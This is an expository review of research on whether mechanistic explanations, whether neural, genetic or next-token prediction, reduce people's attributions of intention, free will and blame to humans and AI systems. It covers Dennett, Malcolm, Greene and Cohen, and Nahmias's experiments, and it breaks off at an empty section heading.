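# How mechanistic explanations affect people's attributions of agency

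## Explaining behavior by machinery and by reasons

A mechanistic explanation attributes behavior to physical or computational causes, such as neurons, genes, circuits or a training procedure. A mentalistic explanation attributes it to what the agent believes, wants or intends. People use both every day, often about the same event. Psychologists, philosophers and legal scholars study whether hearing about the machinery behind an action makes the action seem less intended, less free or less deserving of blame. The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence, because many people describe a chatbot as a program that only predicts the next word.

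A man steals a wallet from a café table. A witness says that he wanted money and thought the owner had left. A neurologist says that activity in his motor cortex travelled down the spinal cord and closed his fingers. Both can be right. A listener can infer from the witness's explanation how the man would have acted in other circumstances. For example, he would probably have left the wallet alone if the owner had looked round. The listener learns almost nothing of that sort from the neurologist, since the same nerve signals would close the fingers of a man who had mistaken the wallet for his own.

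A listener who has heard only the neurologist may therefore rate the act as less intended because they lack information about motive. They may also give that rating because they think the neural cause makes it less likely that the wish for money caused the act (explaining away), or because they conclude that the man's wishes made no difference to what his hand did (bypassing). An experiment can distinguish these two inferences from a lack of information only if all participants receive the same facts about motive.

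### Mechanisms, reasons and purposes

A teleological explanation accounts for something by its purpose or function. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva, in *Causal Explanation*, give the examples of a detour to a café to get coffee and a blade that is sharp for slicing vegetables. Only the explanation of the detour is also mentalistic, because it involves a person with a goal.

Explanations that cite a purpose seem to explain an earlier fact by a later effect. One philosophical answer, which Lombrozo and Vasilyeva take from Larry Wright, is that the purpose is shorthand for a causal history. When someone makes a detour to get coffee, the intention to get coffee came before the detour. Zebras have stripes for camouflage because striped ancestors hid better and left more offspring, a history that involves no intention.

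A mechanism and a purpose can explain the same fact without contradiction. In an example from *Explanation and inference* (Lombrozo and Gwynne, 2014), a mushroom's toxin is produced by a metabolic process and also defends the mushroom against animals that eat fungi. In the paper's experiments, every participant learned both the mechanism and the purpose. One item described a plant whose speckled pattern comes from a gene and attracts butterflies that help pollinate it. Because all participants knew about the gene and the butterflies, differences in their later answers could not come from knowing different facts, a control that the wallet example lacks.

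### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) used a chess-playing computer to illustrate three strategies for predicting what something will do.

An opponent who takes the physical stance predicts the machine's move by using its physical state and the laws of nature to trace the effects of each input until the machine prints a move. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables to do it in practice. People mostly reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when a computer doesn't respond because nobody has plugged it in.

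From the design stance, the opponent predicts the computer's moves by working through its program, assuming that each part does its job, whatever it is made of. The prediction fails if something malfunctions, and Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which the opponent asks which move is most rational, given the goals of the game (checkmate, winning pieces), the rules, and the information the machine has about the board. This treats the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It fails when the program is too badly designed to find the best move.

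Dennett set aside the question of whether the computer really has beliefs. Someone who prefers to speak of its "information-store" and "goal-specifications" will make the same calculations and predictions. He wrote that the choice of stance is pragmatic and "not intrinsically right or wrong". The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it, and the physical stance when repairing it.

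Taking the intentional stance is also narrower than anthropomorphism, which attributes any human trait to something that is not human. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) gives the example of a cartoon viewer who doesn't believe Donald Duck exists but still understands his anger at the chipmunks who steal his pancakes.

Dennett's stances do not correspond exactly to "mechanistic" and "mentalistic". Design-stance predictions depend on function, which Dennett called teleological. Yet *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) treats design-stance explanations as mechanistic and includes malfunction among them, although Dennett had assigned malfunction to the physical stance. "Its motor stalled" and "its designers built it to hand over cups" can therefore both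 count as mechanistic answers, even though the second credits the robot with a function and helps a listener predict what it will do next.

### What "agency" covers

Attributing agency to something can mean judging that it has goals, acts on intentions, chooses freely, or is responsible. Goal-directedness, the most modest of these, is how well a system's behavior can be predicted by assuming that it pursues some outcome.

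A description can change one of these judgments without changing another. Suppose a woman with an alcohol addiction borrows money and drives across town to the only shop still open. Her behavior is strongly goal-directed. A listener who then hears about changes in her brain's reward circuits may doubt that she chose freely and blame her less, but be just as confident as before that she will make the trip again tomorrow.

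Thellman and colleagues describe a model from earlier research on human behavior in which people call an act intentional only when they see a desire for an outcome, a belief that the act will lead to it, an intention to perform the act, the skill to do so, and awareness of doing it. A beginner who hits the bullseye with her first dart wanted to hit it and tried to, but she lacks the skill, so "she hit it intentionally" sounds wrong. A mechanistic description that bears only on awareness, such as one about reflexes, could lower ratings of intention even when people still see the desire.

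A separate line of research concerns mind perception, the judgment of how much capacity to act and to feel something has. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked website visitors to compare pairs of characters from a set of 13, including an infant, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities or a personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more. Across 2,399 completed surveys, the capacities fell into two groups, which the researchers named Experience (hunger, fear, pain, consciousness and others) and Agency (self-control, morality, memory, planning, thought and others). Respondents judged God to have much agency and little experience.

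Agency and experience were related to different moral judgments. When respondents imagined that two characters had both caused a death, they tended to think the one with more agency deserved more punishment (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.22 for experience). Reluctance to harm a character was more strongly correlated with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). These correlations are based on only thirteen characters, but the differences between them are large.

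In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) replicated this result but argued that it shows how people sort characters, not how they sort capacities. Most participants in their studies judged a single character on 40 capacities; in the first study, 405 people rated either a beetle or a robot. The capacities fell into three groups, which the researchers called body, heart and mind, and the capacities related to agency were spread across them. Free will belonged with hunger and pain in the body group, self-restraint with guilt and pride in the heart group, and working toward a goal with memory and sight in the mind group. Across the four studies combined, having intentions belonged about equally to all three groups.

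There is also evidence that people perceive mind along a single dimension. In *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) ran four studies in which students rated about 40 entities, from rocks and viruses to adult humans. A single dimension from "no mind" to "highly developed mind" fitted the ratings best. However, the studies used only 11 capacities in total, and a list that includes rocks invites one broad judgment of how much mind each entity has. A study of mechanistic descriptions keeps the target fixed and asks about several capacities, which is closer to what Weisman and colleagues did. Weisman and colleagues' result is a reason to ask about goals, intentions and free will separately, since an average could hide a fall in one and no change in another.

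### How studies measure these judgments

The most common method is the vignette, a short description of an action that participants then rate. Thellman and colleagues used eight, including "Ellis mops the floor" and "Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner", and asked how intentional, controllable and desirable each behavior was. Ellis was a person for 47 participants and a humanoid robot for 43. The researchers added pictures because people who only read about a robot mopping might imagine a human.

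To test how a description affects people's attributions, researchers vary the description and keep its target the same. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a video presenting language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Participants then rated how much they thought such models had each of 40 mental capacities. Comparison with the no-video group helps show whether a gap between the machine and companion groups arose because one video lowered ratings or the other raised them.

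Different studies can base an "agency score" on different questions. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, participants rated statements about a robot, such as "George can make plans", on the usual 1-to-7 scale. The analysis of the first experiment found three groups of items. The researchers then forced the analysis to produce two groups, which left five items under agency and 13 under experience.

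In other studies, participants choose between descriptions or place a slider between them. Marchesi and colleagues showed 106 people 34 photo stories about a humanoid robot called iCub, each with a slider running from a mechanistic sentence to a mentalistic one. This format detects a leaning that people might not report if asked directly. It also sets the two descriptions against each other, because someone who thinks both are true can only leave the slider near the middle. The sentences are also hard to word. When 14 philosophy graduates rated drafts from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic), the mechanistic ones averaged 4.3, close to neutral, and the team rewrote 15 pairs.

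### Reading an effect size and a Bayes factor

Because scales differ, researchers convert the gap between two groups into a standardized effect size. The usual one, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

Suppose that people who read about a thief's motives rate his intention at 5.0 out of 7 on average, people who read about his neurons rate it at 4.4, and the standard deviation is 1.5. The effect size *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, so here it is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who read about motives will give a higher rating than a random person who read about neurons about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were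 no effect. The averages can therefore differ even when most of the ratings in the two groups overlap.

An estimate from a small sample is imprecise. With 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around an estimated effect of 0.4 runs from about 0 to 0.8, so the true effect could be large or close to zero. With 500 in each group, it runs from about 0.27 to 0.53.

A Bayes factor measures how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. If the data are six times as probable under "the description has an effect" as under "it has none", the Bayes factor for an effect is 6. Multiplying a reader's prior odds by this factor gives the updated odds, so even odds become 6 to 1 and a sceptic's odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 2. A value near 1 favors neither hypothesis. Bayes factors are useful for failed replications because they can provide evidence for no effect,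 which an ordinary non-significant result cannot. The value depends on how large an effect the researchers assumed under the first hypothesis.

### How developers train and run a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights that turn an input text into an output. Developers first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first stage of training, pretraining, uses next-token prediction. The network receives the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that did come next. If the passage begins "The kettle is on the" and the next token is "stove", the penalty is 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and 0.22 for a probability of 0.8. The program slightly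 adjusts the weights to lower the penalty, and repeats this process over a very large body of text.

To produce text, software draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the input, and runs the model again on the longer text.

After pretraining, a language model continues documents, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations, and then commonly by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates a whole answer and a scorer grades it. The scorer may be a second model fitted to people's preferences, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Training makes the token choices in high-scoring answers more probable and those in low-scoring answers less so. The model still outputs a probability for each next token, but there is no recorded next token to match. The phrase "next-token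 predictor" accurately describes the pretraining task and the form of the output, but it leaves out the scoring, and people dispute whether it is fair to call the model "just" a next-token predictor.

An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. Software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command line, all as text. When the model outputs a request for a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent repairing a program may repeat this loop dozens of times, opening a file in one pass, running the tests in another, and changing a line after an error message in a third.

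### Attributing too much and too little

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which most of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. *LLMorphism* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. For most of history, open-ended and meaningful language came almost only from people, so listeners take fluent replies as a sign of a mind. Someone who begins by attributing experience to ChatGPT, then attributes less after hearing about next-token prediction, may be correcting a mistake.

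Judging a rating too low therefore requires a standard outside the ratings. For goal-directedness, that standard can be predictive success. *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory* quotes Dennett's claim that only the success of the predictive strategy can confirm that a belief exists. By the same standard, people under-attribute goal-directedness when they credit a system with less of it than best predicts the system's behavior, and over-attribute it when they credit the system with more.

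Two observers might disagree about whether an agent will try another route when its usual method of getting a program working is blocked. The first thinks of the agent as a text predictor and puts the chance at 20%. The second thinks of it as pursuing the result and says 80%. If the agent tries another route in 80 of 100 such cases, the first observer's average squared error is 0.52 and the second's is 0.16, so the first attributed too little agency. If it does so in only 20 cases, the errors swap and the second attributed too much. A framing study that compares ratings with and without a mechanistic description does not check them against outcomes, so it can show that the description lowered the ratings but not that the lower ratings are wrong.

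The comparison implied by "best predicts" also has to be limited to methods that an observer can actually carry out, and it has to include the simplest one that works. Without the first limit, physics could in principle predict the chess computer's moves with no mention of goals. The second limit matters for a thermostat, the example *Interrogating artificial agency* uses to explain the stances. When a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, an observer can predict this from its design as accurately as by attributing desires to it.

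The standard does not apply to every judgment called agency. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) separates observable performance from claims about the underlying capacities, and grants that accounts based on performance establish at most a functional, "as-if" agency. An observer can predict everything a system or person does without knowing whether they feel anything, acted freely or deserve blame.

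## Theories of why a mechanism might displace an agent

There are four accounts of why hearing about a mechanism might make someone see less agency in an act. Two are the inferences in the wallet example, explaining away and bypassing. The third is explanatory exclusion, in which the listener thinks that a complete physical cause leaves no causal role for an intention. The fourth is intuitive dualism, the tendency to think of a person and their brain as two actors, so that blaming one excuses the other.

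### Explaining away

At an auction, a man's arm goes up. He may have intended to bid, or he may have had a muscle spasm. Suppose the auctioneer gives the intention a prior probability of 0.5 and a spasm 0.2, and thinks that neither makes the other more likely. Either cause alone raises the arm with probability 0.8, both together raise it with probability 0.96, and without either the arm stays down. Three combinations can then produce a raised arm:

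- intention without spasm: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.320
- intention with spasm: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.096
- spasm without intention: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.080

When the auctioneer sees the arm go up, the probability that the man intended to bid rises from 0.5 to 0.84:

$$P(\text{intention} \mid \text{act}) = \frac{0.320 + 0.096}{0.320 + 0.096 + 0.080} = 0.84$$

If someone then tells her that the man had a spasm at that moment, only the last two combinations remain, and the probability drops to 0.55:

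$$P(\text{intention} \mid \text{act, spasm}) = \frac{0.096}{0.096 + 0.080} = 0.55$$

This takes the auctioneer roughly back to where she started. The spasm accounts for the movement, so the movement is now weak evidence about what the man wanted. But she has no reason to put the probability that he wanted to bid below 0.5, so the calculation doesn't support concluding that he did not want to.

Suppose instead that the man admits he was trying to bid. The auctioneer can still wonder whether the intention or the spasm raised his arm. The figure of 0.96 fits the assumption that each cause independently fails one time in five (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). On that assumption, the probability that his intention was enough to raise the arm falls from 0.96 to 0.83 when she hears about the spasm. An experiment that tells every participant the motive should therefore find less explaining away, but it may still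 find some.

The result reverses if the mechanism is the means by which the intention acts, as it would be if the spasm were replaced with a burst of activity in the man's motor cortex. The intention again has a prior of 0.5. The activity occurs with probability 0.9 if he intends to bid and 0.1 if he doesn't, and the arm goes up with probability 0.8 if the activity occurs and 0.1 if it doesn't. A raised arm then has probability 0.73 with the intention (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 0.17 without it (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1), so seeing the arm go up raises the probability of the intention to 0.73 / 0.90 = 0.81. Learning that the activity occurred raises it further, to 0.90, because the activity is better evidence of the intention than the movement was. If the activity is the intention, in the way that a wave is moving water, learning about it makes the intention certain.

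A mechanism should lower an attribution of intention if it is a rival explanation for the action, but not if it is the physical process that realizes the intention. It must also be new information to the listener. Someone who already assumes that a brain process lies behind every movement learns nothing from hearing that neurons fired, but might still be surprised to hear of a tumor.

Many descriptions of brain activity don't specify whether the activity replaces a person's deliberation or is how that deliberation happens. Nahmias's *Is Free Will an Illusion?* describes a pilot study in which 152 people read about an imaginary experiment where brain scans predicted which course a student would choose. One group saw a headline announcing that free will is an illusion and a quotation comparing conscious experience to a spectator watching a play. In that group, 63% thought the experiment gave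 evidence against free will. The other group read the same findings under a headline about how free will works, with a scientist explaining that the brain processes were how deliberation happens. Only 16% of them saw evidence against free will, and 68% saw evidence for it. This fits the idea that people can interpret the same finding either way. But both headlines also revealed the scientist's conclusion, and Nahmias acknowledges that participants may simply have accepted it.

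### Explanatory exclusion

Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, argued that a complete neural explanation would leave no room for intentions. He imagined a future theory with laws stating that whenever an organism of a certain structure is in a certain neural state, it makes a certain movement. The theory would explain every bodily movement except those due to an outside push or pull, without referring to desires or purposes.

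Malcolm's example is a man who climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto a roof. If the theory is true, the electrical and chemical state of the man's body is sufficient for each of his movements up the ladder. Malcolm inferred that the man would have moved in exactly the same way without intending to fetch the hat or even to climb. But if an intention causes a movement, the movement would not have happened without it. Malcolm concluded that if the theory is true, intentions never cause movements.

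Malcolm's argument makes a much stronger claim than explaining away does. The auctioneer weighs how likely a spasm was and becomes less certain that the movement was intentional. On Malcolm's argument, ordinary neural activity in a healthy man is enough to rule out his intention as a cause of the movement, however probable it is that he had the intention.

Malcolm then concluded that nobody could consistently assert the neural theory. He thought it true by the meaning of "want" that a man will climb if he wants his hat, believes he must climb to get it, and faces no obstacle or competing concern. A discovery about the brain could not make this principle false. It could only show that the principle never applies, because nobody has any wants or beliefs. But asserting something is an intentional act, so anyone who asserted the neural theory would be a counterexample to it. Malcolm did not think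 this proved the theory false.

Malcolm also compared neurons to a hidden motor. If a man turns a doorknob but a concealed electric mechanism opens the door, and the knob has no effect, then he did not open the door. If a second mechanism turned the knob, he did not turn that either. By the same reasoning, if a neural theory explains the motion of his hand, he did not move his hand. Malcolm noticed that the cases differ. With the door and the knob, the man did something that would normally have worked, but a mechanism made it irrelevant. When he moves his hand, there is no earlier action of his for the neurons to make irrelevant. The motor is plainly a rival cause to the man, but Malcolm needed a further argument to show that the neurons are one too.

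In a postscript, Malcolm admitted that he did not believe he had proved that a movement cannot have both a complete neural explanation and a complete purposive one. But he reported that, for him and for others, a sequence of sounds "tends to lose the aspect of speech" when they think of it as having neural causes, especially if they imagine a technician controlling it. He wondered whether a misleading picture was responsible. As a claim about psychology, his report is more useful than his argument, because researchers can test whether other people have the same reaction.

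The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave a later version of the exclusion argument in 1998. As Nahmias summarizes it, every conscious process goes together with a neural process, and the neural process does all the causing, so the conscious properties cause nothing. Unlike Malcolm's argument, this one allows that the man's brain would have been different if he had not wanted his hat.

### Bypassing

Few people have read the exclusion argument, but many may believe something like its conclusion, that wishes and decisions make no difference to what people do. *Free will and responsibility* (Nahmias, 2012) distinguishes this belief, called bypassing, from determinism, the thesis that the state of the universe at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. If a student turns down a course because she dislikes it, and would have signed up had she disliked it less,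 then her dislike made a difference even if earlier events determined it. Nahmias and Murray found that people who deny free will in a deterministic world tend to be those who think determinism involves bypassing, and they argue that these people have misunderstood determinism.

Brain research does not establish determinism. In *Neuroscientific challenges to free will and responsibility*, Roskies points out that current models treat many neural events, such as whether a neuron fires, as random, and that neuroscience cannot show whether this randomness is fundamental or only reflects ignorance. She writes that if Nahmias is right, neuroscience will not substantially change people's views of moral agency unless they think it rules out mental causes.

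A mechanistic explanation sometimes rules out a person's wishes as a cause. When a doctor taps a patient's knee and the leg kicks, the patient's wishes make no difference. The physiologist Benjamin Libet thought he had found something similar in voluntary movement. He asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it and to report when they became aware of the urge. A characteristic brain signal began about half a second before the movement, but people reported becoming aware of the urge only about 150 milliseconds before it. Libet took this as evidence that the conscious intention did not cause the movement.

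Nahmias replies that the early signal may be part of the build-up to a conscious decision, which would then still have a role, and that participants may have been reporting an urge rather than a decision. Libet also left out occasions when people felt the urge but did not move, so his data cannot show that the signal was enough to produce a movement. Knowing that someone's brain caused a particular movement does not establish whether bypassing happened, because that depends on how the relevant brain processes connect to the movement.

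People may think that if the brain does everything, nothing remains for the mind to do, because they have no idea how a mental state could be a brain state. Nahmias therefore predicts that brain explanations will seem less threatening once science can explain how conscious states work in the brain and affect behavior.

### The person and the brain as rivals

*For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything* (Greene and Cohen, 2004) predicts that the more vividly neuroscience shows the causes of behavior, the less people will think offenders deserve punishment.

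Greene and Cohen begin with the legal scholar Stephen Morse's view that a defendant is responsible if he had a general capacity for rational behavior. Morse argues that because every act has causes in the brain, such a cause excuses a defendant only if it impaired that capacity. He calls the belief that a brain cause is an excuse in itself "the fundamental psycholegal error". Greene and Cohen agree that the law as written requires Morse's standard. But in their view, people keep making the error because they care about something else, which Greene and Cohen phrase as "Was it him, or was it his brain?"

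Asking whether a person or his brain is to blame makes sense only if the two are separate. Greene and Cohen find the same assumption in Jonathan Pincus, an expert on criminal behavior, who compared the will to a composer and the brain to an orchestra, either of which might be at fault for a bad performance. They object that the brain is both the composer and the orchestra.

Greene and Cohen trace this to two ways of thinking that may rely on different mental systems. "Folk physics" deals with objects that move only when something moves them, and "folk psychology" deals with agents that have beliefs and desires. They suggest that people intuitively think of a mind as an uncaused cause, so once people see a man as a physical system, they stop seeing a mind, and he seems no more blameworthy than a brick. Part of their evidence is a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which a large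 triangle bumps into a small circle. Most viewers see a bully chasing a victim, but a patient with damage to both amygdalae, brain structures important for social understanding, described the film without any social terms. Findings like this support the existence of separate systems, but they do not show that using one switches the other off, which the prediction depends on.

Greene and Cohen also imagine a murderer, Mr Puppet. A scientist chose his genes and planned his upbringing to make him a criminal. He is as rational as other murderers, and his own beliefs and desires produced the killing, yet Greene and Cohen expect readers to see him as a pawn. If readers do, neither bypassing nor a contest between Mr Puppet and his brain can be the reason. He seems to be excused because someone else arranged what he would want. A study that explains a crime by genes or childhood may therefore lower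 blame by raising doubts about where the offender's desires came from, even if participants accept that he acted on them.

Some evidence counts against the idea that most people's belief in free will rests on dualism. Nahmias reports a survey of almost 400 people, representative of the US population, in which 29% agreed that people without non-physical souls would lack free will, 41% disagreed and 30% were neutral. Most people do say that humans have such souls, but they can believe this without thinking that free will depends on it. However, surveys of explicit beliefs could miss the sort of intuition that Greene and Cohen think even committed materialists share.

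An experiment on wording comes closer to testing this. Liad Mudrik and Uri Maoz had coined the term "double subject fallacy" for writing that treats the brain and the person as two subjects with different mental states, as in "the brain knows our decisions before we do". In *Does It Matter Whether You or Your Brain Did It?*, Maoz, Sita and colleagues (2019) tested whether such wording makes defendants seem less guilty. Participants read about a driver, Jim, charged with hitting someone with intent to kill. All learned that an area of his brain linked to aggression was unusually active. Half read that Jim's brain makes him have aggressive feelings and that he struggles with his brain. The others read that Jim has aggressive feelings and struggles with himself.

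In the first experiment, with 609 people, the brain wording lowered ratings of guilt from 4.56 to 4.28 on a 7-point scale (*p* = 0.036, *d* about 0.15), but the Bayes factor of 0.47 slightly favored no effect. Two larger experiments followed, with sample sizes and analyses registered in advance. With 1,897 people and a new story about a falling flower pot, the average was 3.34 with the brain wording and 3.28 without it. With 1,810 people and the original story, the average was 4.09 with the brain wording and 4.15 without it, and the data were about 15 times more probable if the wording had no effect. Participants were clearly reading the stories, because changing the evidence of Jim's intent moved the average from 2.17 to 6.04.

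This is good evidence that the choice between "Jim" and "Jim's brain" has little effect on ratings of guilt in stories like these, but weaker evidence against intuitive dualism as a whole. Both versions mentioned the brain area, so the experiment could not show the effect of mentioning it. The brain wording attributed Jim's feelings, but not his driving, to his brain, so someone could think that his brain made him angry but he alone chose to hit the victim.

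Whether the wording is a mistake is also disputed. Levy (2014), in *Is Neurolaw Conceptually Confused?*, argues that people can attribute psychological properties to brain states without conceptual error. If so, the only error would be treating the brain as a second agent competing with the person.

### Can both explanations be true?

Dennett (1973) defended compatibilism in *Mechanism and Responsibility*, arguing that a mechanistic and an intentional explanation of the same behavior can both be true. According to Puttergill (1997), in *Dennett's compatibilism considered*, this defense relies on a systematic account of intentional explanation. Dennett's stances suggest how the two explanations can be compatible. An engineer who traces a chess computer's move through its circuits assumes neither that the move is rational nor that it isn't. Even if her account is complete, it can also be true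 that the computer moved its queen to avoid losing it.

The intentional explanation also covers cases that no single mechanistic explanation covers. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives the example of an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells. The explanation "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide it" applies to all of these behaviors and only to them, while no single chemical explanation does.

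The compatibilist reply is that Malcolm is wrong about what would have happened if the man on the ladder had not wanted his hat. The man's brain would presumably have been in a different state, and the neural laws would then have predicted a different movement. The laws determine what follows from a given brain state, but they do not imply that he would have been in the same state without the desire.

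In another of Malcolm's examples, a boy runs after a ball while a technician either predicts his steps from his brain states or controls them. Malcolm thought that enough demonstrations of this kind would lead people to regard one another as mechanisms. But the two cases differ if the ball bounces off to the left. If the technician is only predicting his steps, the boy will see the ball and turn, because he still has the purpose of chasing it. Control removes that purpose, so the boy will keep going the same way unless the technician turns him.

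Malcolm had objected to the claim that an intention is identical with a brain state. He argued that it makes no sense to look for an intention's location in the brain, and that nobody had explained how having an intention and being in a neural state could be one property rather than two that always occur together. This is a weak answer to the reply about the ladder, which requires only that the intention could not have been missing while everything in the brain stayed the same, not that the intention and the brain state are identical.

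Kim's version of the argument grants that much, so it is harder to answer. An exclusionist can compare the intention to the hum of an engine. A car whose engine isn't humming usually isn't moving, but the hum doesn't turn the wheels. The compatibilist can respond that a mechanic could muffle the hum without stopping the car, whereas nobody could remove the man's wish for his hat without changing his brain. Nahmias adds that the argument proves too much. If only the lowest physical level causes anything, then neurons cause nothing either, and a bird's wings play no part in its flight. The compatibilists seem to have the better argument, although some philosophers still disagree. In *Mechanism and Rationality*, Williamson argues, against several compatibilist theories, that the two kinds of explanation are incompatible.

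People may reason as Malcolm did even if he was wrong, so finding out which account describes them takes experiments. More than one account could be right, since explaining away, exclusion and dualism could each lead people to believe in bypassing.

| Account | Result that would count for it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining away | Ratings of intention fall when the mechanism is an independent alternative to the motive, and hold steady or rise when it is the means by which the motive acts. | Ratings fall just as far when participants understand that the mechanism carries out the intention. |
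| Explanatory exclusion | Ratings fall when the neural cause is complete, even if participants accept that the intention depends on the brain. | Participants accept a complete neural cause and still say that the intention caused the act. |
| Bypassing | Free will and blame fall mainly among people who say that the agent's thoughts and desires made no difference. | Free will and blame fall equally among people who say that those thoughts and desires caused the act. |
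| Intuitive dualism | Blaming "his brain" for an act excuses him more than attributing the same act to "him", especially among people who think of the two as separate. | The wording makes no difference, even when it attributes the act itself to the brain. |

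## Judging decisions described as brain events

The most direct way to test these accounts is to describe the same decisions as caused either by neurons or by thoughts, and compare how free and responsible people judge the decision-makers to be. Nahmias (2006) asked students to imagine a planet called Erta, whose inhabitants look, talk and behave much like humans but have far more advanced science (*Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*).

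Some students read a neural version, in which Ertan neuroscientists have discovered that chemical reactions and neural processes in the brain completely cause every decision, and that earlier events involving genes and the physical environment completely cause those processes. Others read a psychological version, in which Ertan psychologists have discovered that thoughts, desires and plans completely cause every decision, and that earlier events involving genes and upbringing completely cause these in turn. In both versions, earlier events completely cause what Ertans do. The students then answered two questions.

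| Students who answered yes | Neural version | Psychological version |
|---|---|---|
| Can Ertans act of their own free will? | 4 of 22 (18%) | 18 of 25 (72%) |
| Do Ertans deserve credit or blame for their actions? | 4 of 21 (19%) | 17 of 22 (77%) |

These differences are very large, but only 49 students took part in the comparison. For free will, the 95% confidence interval around the 54-point gap runs from about 30 to 78 points.

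Nahmias excluded students who failed a check of whether they had understood that the causes were complete. About a third of those who read the neural version failed, and roughly three-quarters of those who failed said that Ertans were free and responsible. Many explained that Ertans are like us, and that brain chemistry and genes can't explain everything we do. They seem to have refused to imagine the discovery. Counting them would raise the share who thought Ertans free in the neural version from 18% to about 37%. Students who failed the check on the psychological version answered much like those who passed, so including everyone shrinks the gap between the two versions to roughly 30 points.

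Leaving these students out makes sense if the question is what people conclude when they accept that a decision has a complete neural cause. But outside an experiment, people can disbelieve what they hear about the brain, so the smaller gap is a better guide to how a news report might affect them.

The two versions differ in more than the kind of cause. Unlike "physical environment", "upbringing" suggests parents and teachers. The neural version doesn't mention what an Ertan wants or plans, so some readers may have lacked information about motives, like someone who hears only the neurologist's account of the stolen wallet.

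### Determinism or neurons?

Nahmias considered another explanation for his result. Perhaps people think that determinism rules out free will, but only notice the determinism when they read about neurons. When they read about desires, they may assume that Ertans freely choose which desires to have. If so, the neural description should lower attributions of free will much less when the story is not deterministic, but Nahmias predicted that it would lower them just as much.

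Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran tested this in 2007 by varying both the kind of cause and whether the story was deterministic. Figdor and Phelan (2015), in *Is Free Will Necessary For Moral Responsibility?*, report that in both the deterministic and the indeterministic stories, the neural wording lowered agreement that people had free will, were morally responsible and deserved praise or blame, and that their actions were up to them. According to Nahmias, most participants in the deterministic cases thought free will and responsibility could survive if the causes were thoughts and desires, but most saw a threat if the causes were neural and chemical.

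This finding has held up in one replication. For *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (Cova et al., 2018), 20 research teams in eight countries repeated 40 studies, and about 70% of the results replicated. FORRT's page *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Mechanism*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists the 2007 study among the successes. That is good evidence that the effect exists, but readers can't tell from the word "successful" how large it was in the replication.

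Nahmias also tested whether people exempt human choices from ordinary causation. He asked 99 students to imagine re-creating the universe over and over with the same starting conditions and laws. He then asked whether a particular lightning bolt would hit the same tree each time, whether a woman would choose vanilla ice cream over chocolate each time, and whether another woman would steal the same necklace each time. For the lightning, 42 said yes, and 36 said yes for each of the choices. Only nine students thought that the lightning would always strike the tree but that the choices could turn out differently. If people intuitively treat the mind as an uncaused cause, as Greene and Cohen suggest, many more should have answered this way. The evidence is ambiguous, however. The question asked whether everything would happen the same way, so some students may have said no about the lightning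 because they were thinking of human choices elsewhere in the universe.

Other results suggest that people see determinism as a threat to free will and responsibility even when the brain isn't mentioned. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) described a "Universe A" in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens. Of the participants who answered a general question about this universe, 84% denied that anyone in it could be fully morally responsible. Carstensen's thesis on the ordinary concept of free will found that laypeople think free will is incompatible with determinism but compatible with chance.

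Nahmias blames the wording of Universe A for part of that 84%. Participants read that, given the past, each decision "has to happen the way that it does". They also read that in a contrasting Universe B, human decisions do not have to happen the way they do. In symbols, if *P*₀ is the past state of the world, *L* the laws of nature, *P* the present state, and the box means "necessarily", determinism implies

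$$\Box\,[(P_0 \wedge L) \rightarrow P]$$

Determinism doesn't imply □*P*, which would mean that the present had to be as it is whatever came before. Suppose a woman orders vanilla because she prefers it. Under determinism, she might well have ordered chocolate if her preferences had been different, whereas if □*P* were true, she would have ordered vanilla whatever her preferences. A participant who reads "has to happen" in this stronger way will conclude that preferences make no difference, which is close to bypassing. It isn't certain that many participants read it this way, and Nahmias says he isn't confident that further experiments would support his view.

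### Measuring bypassing

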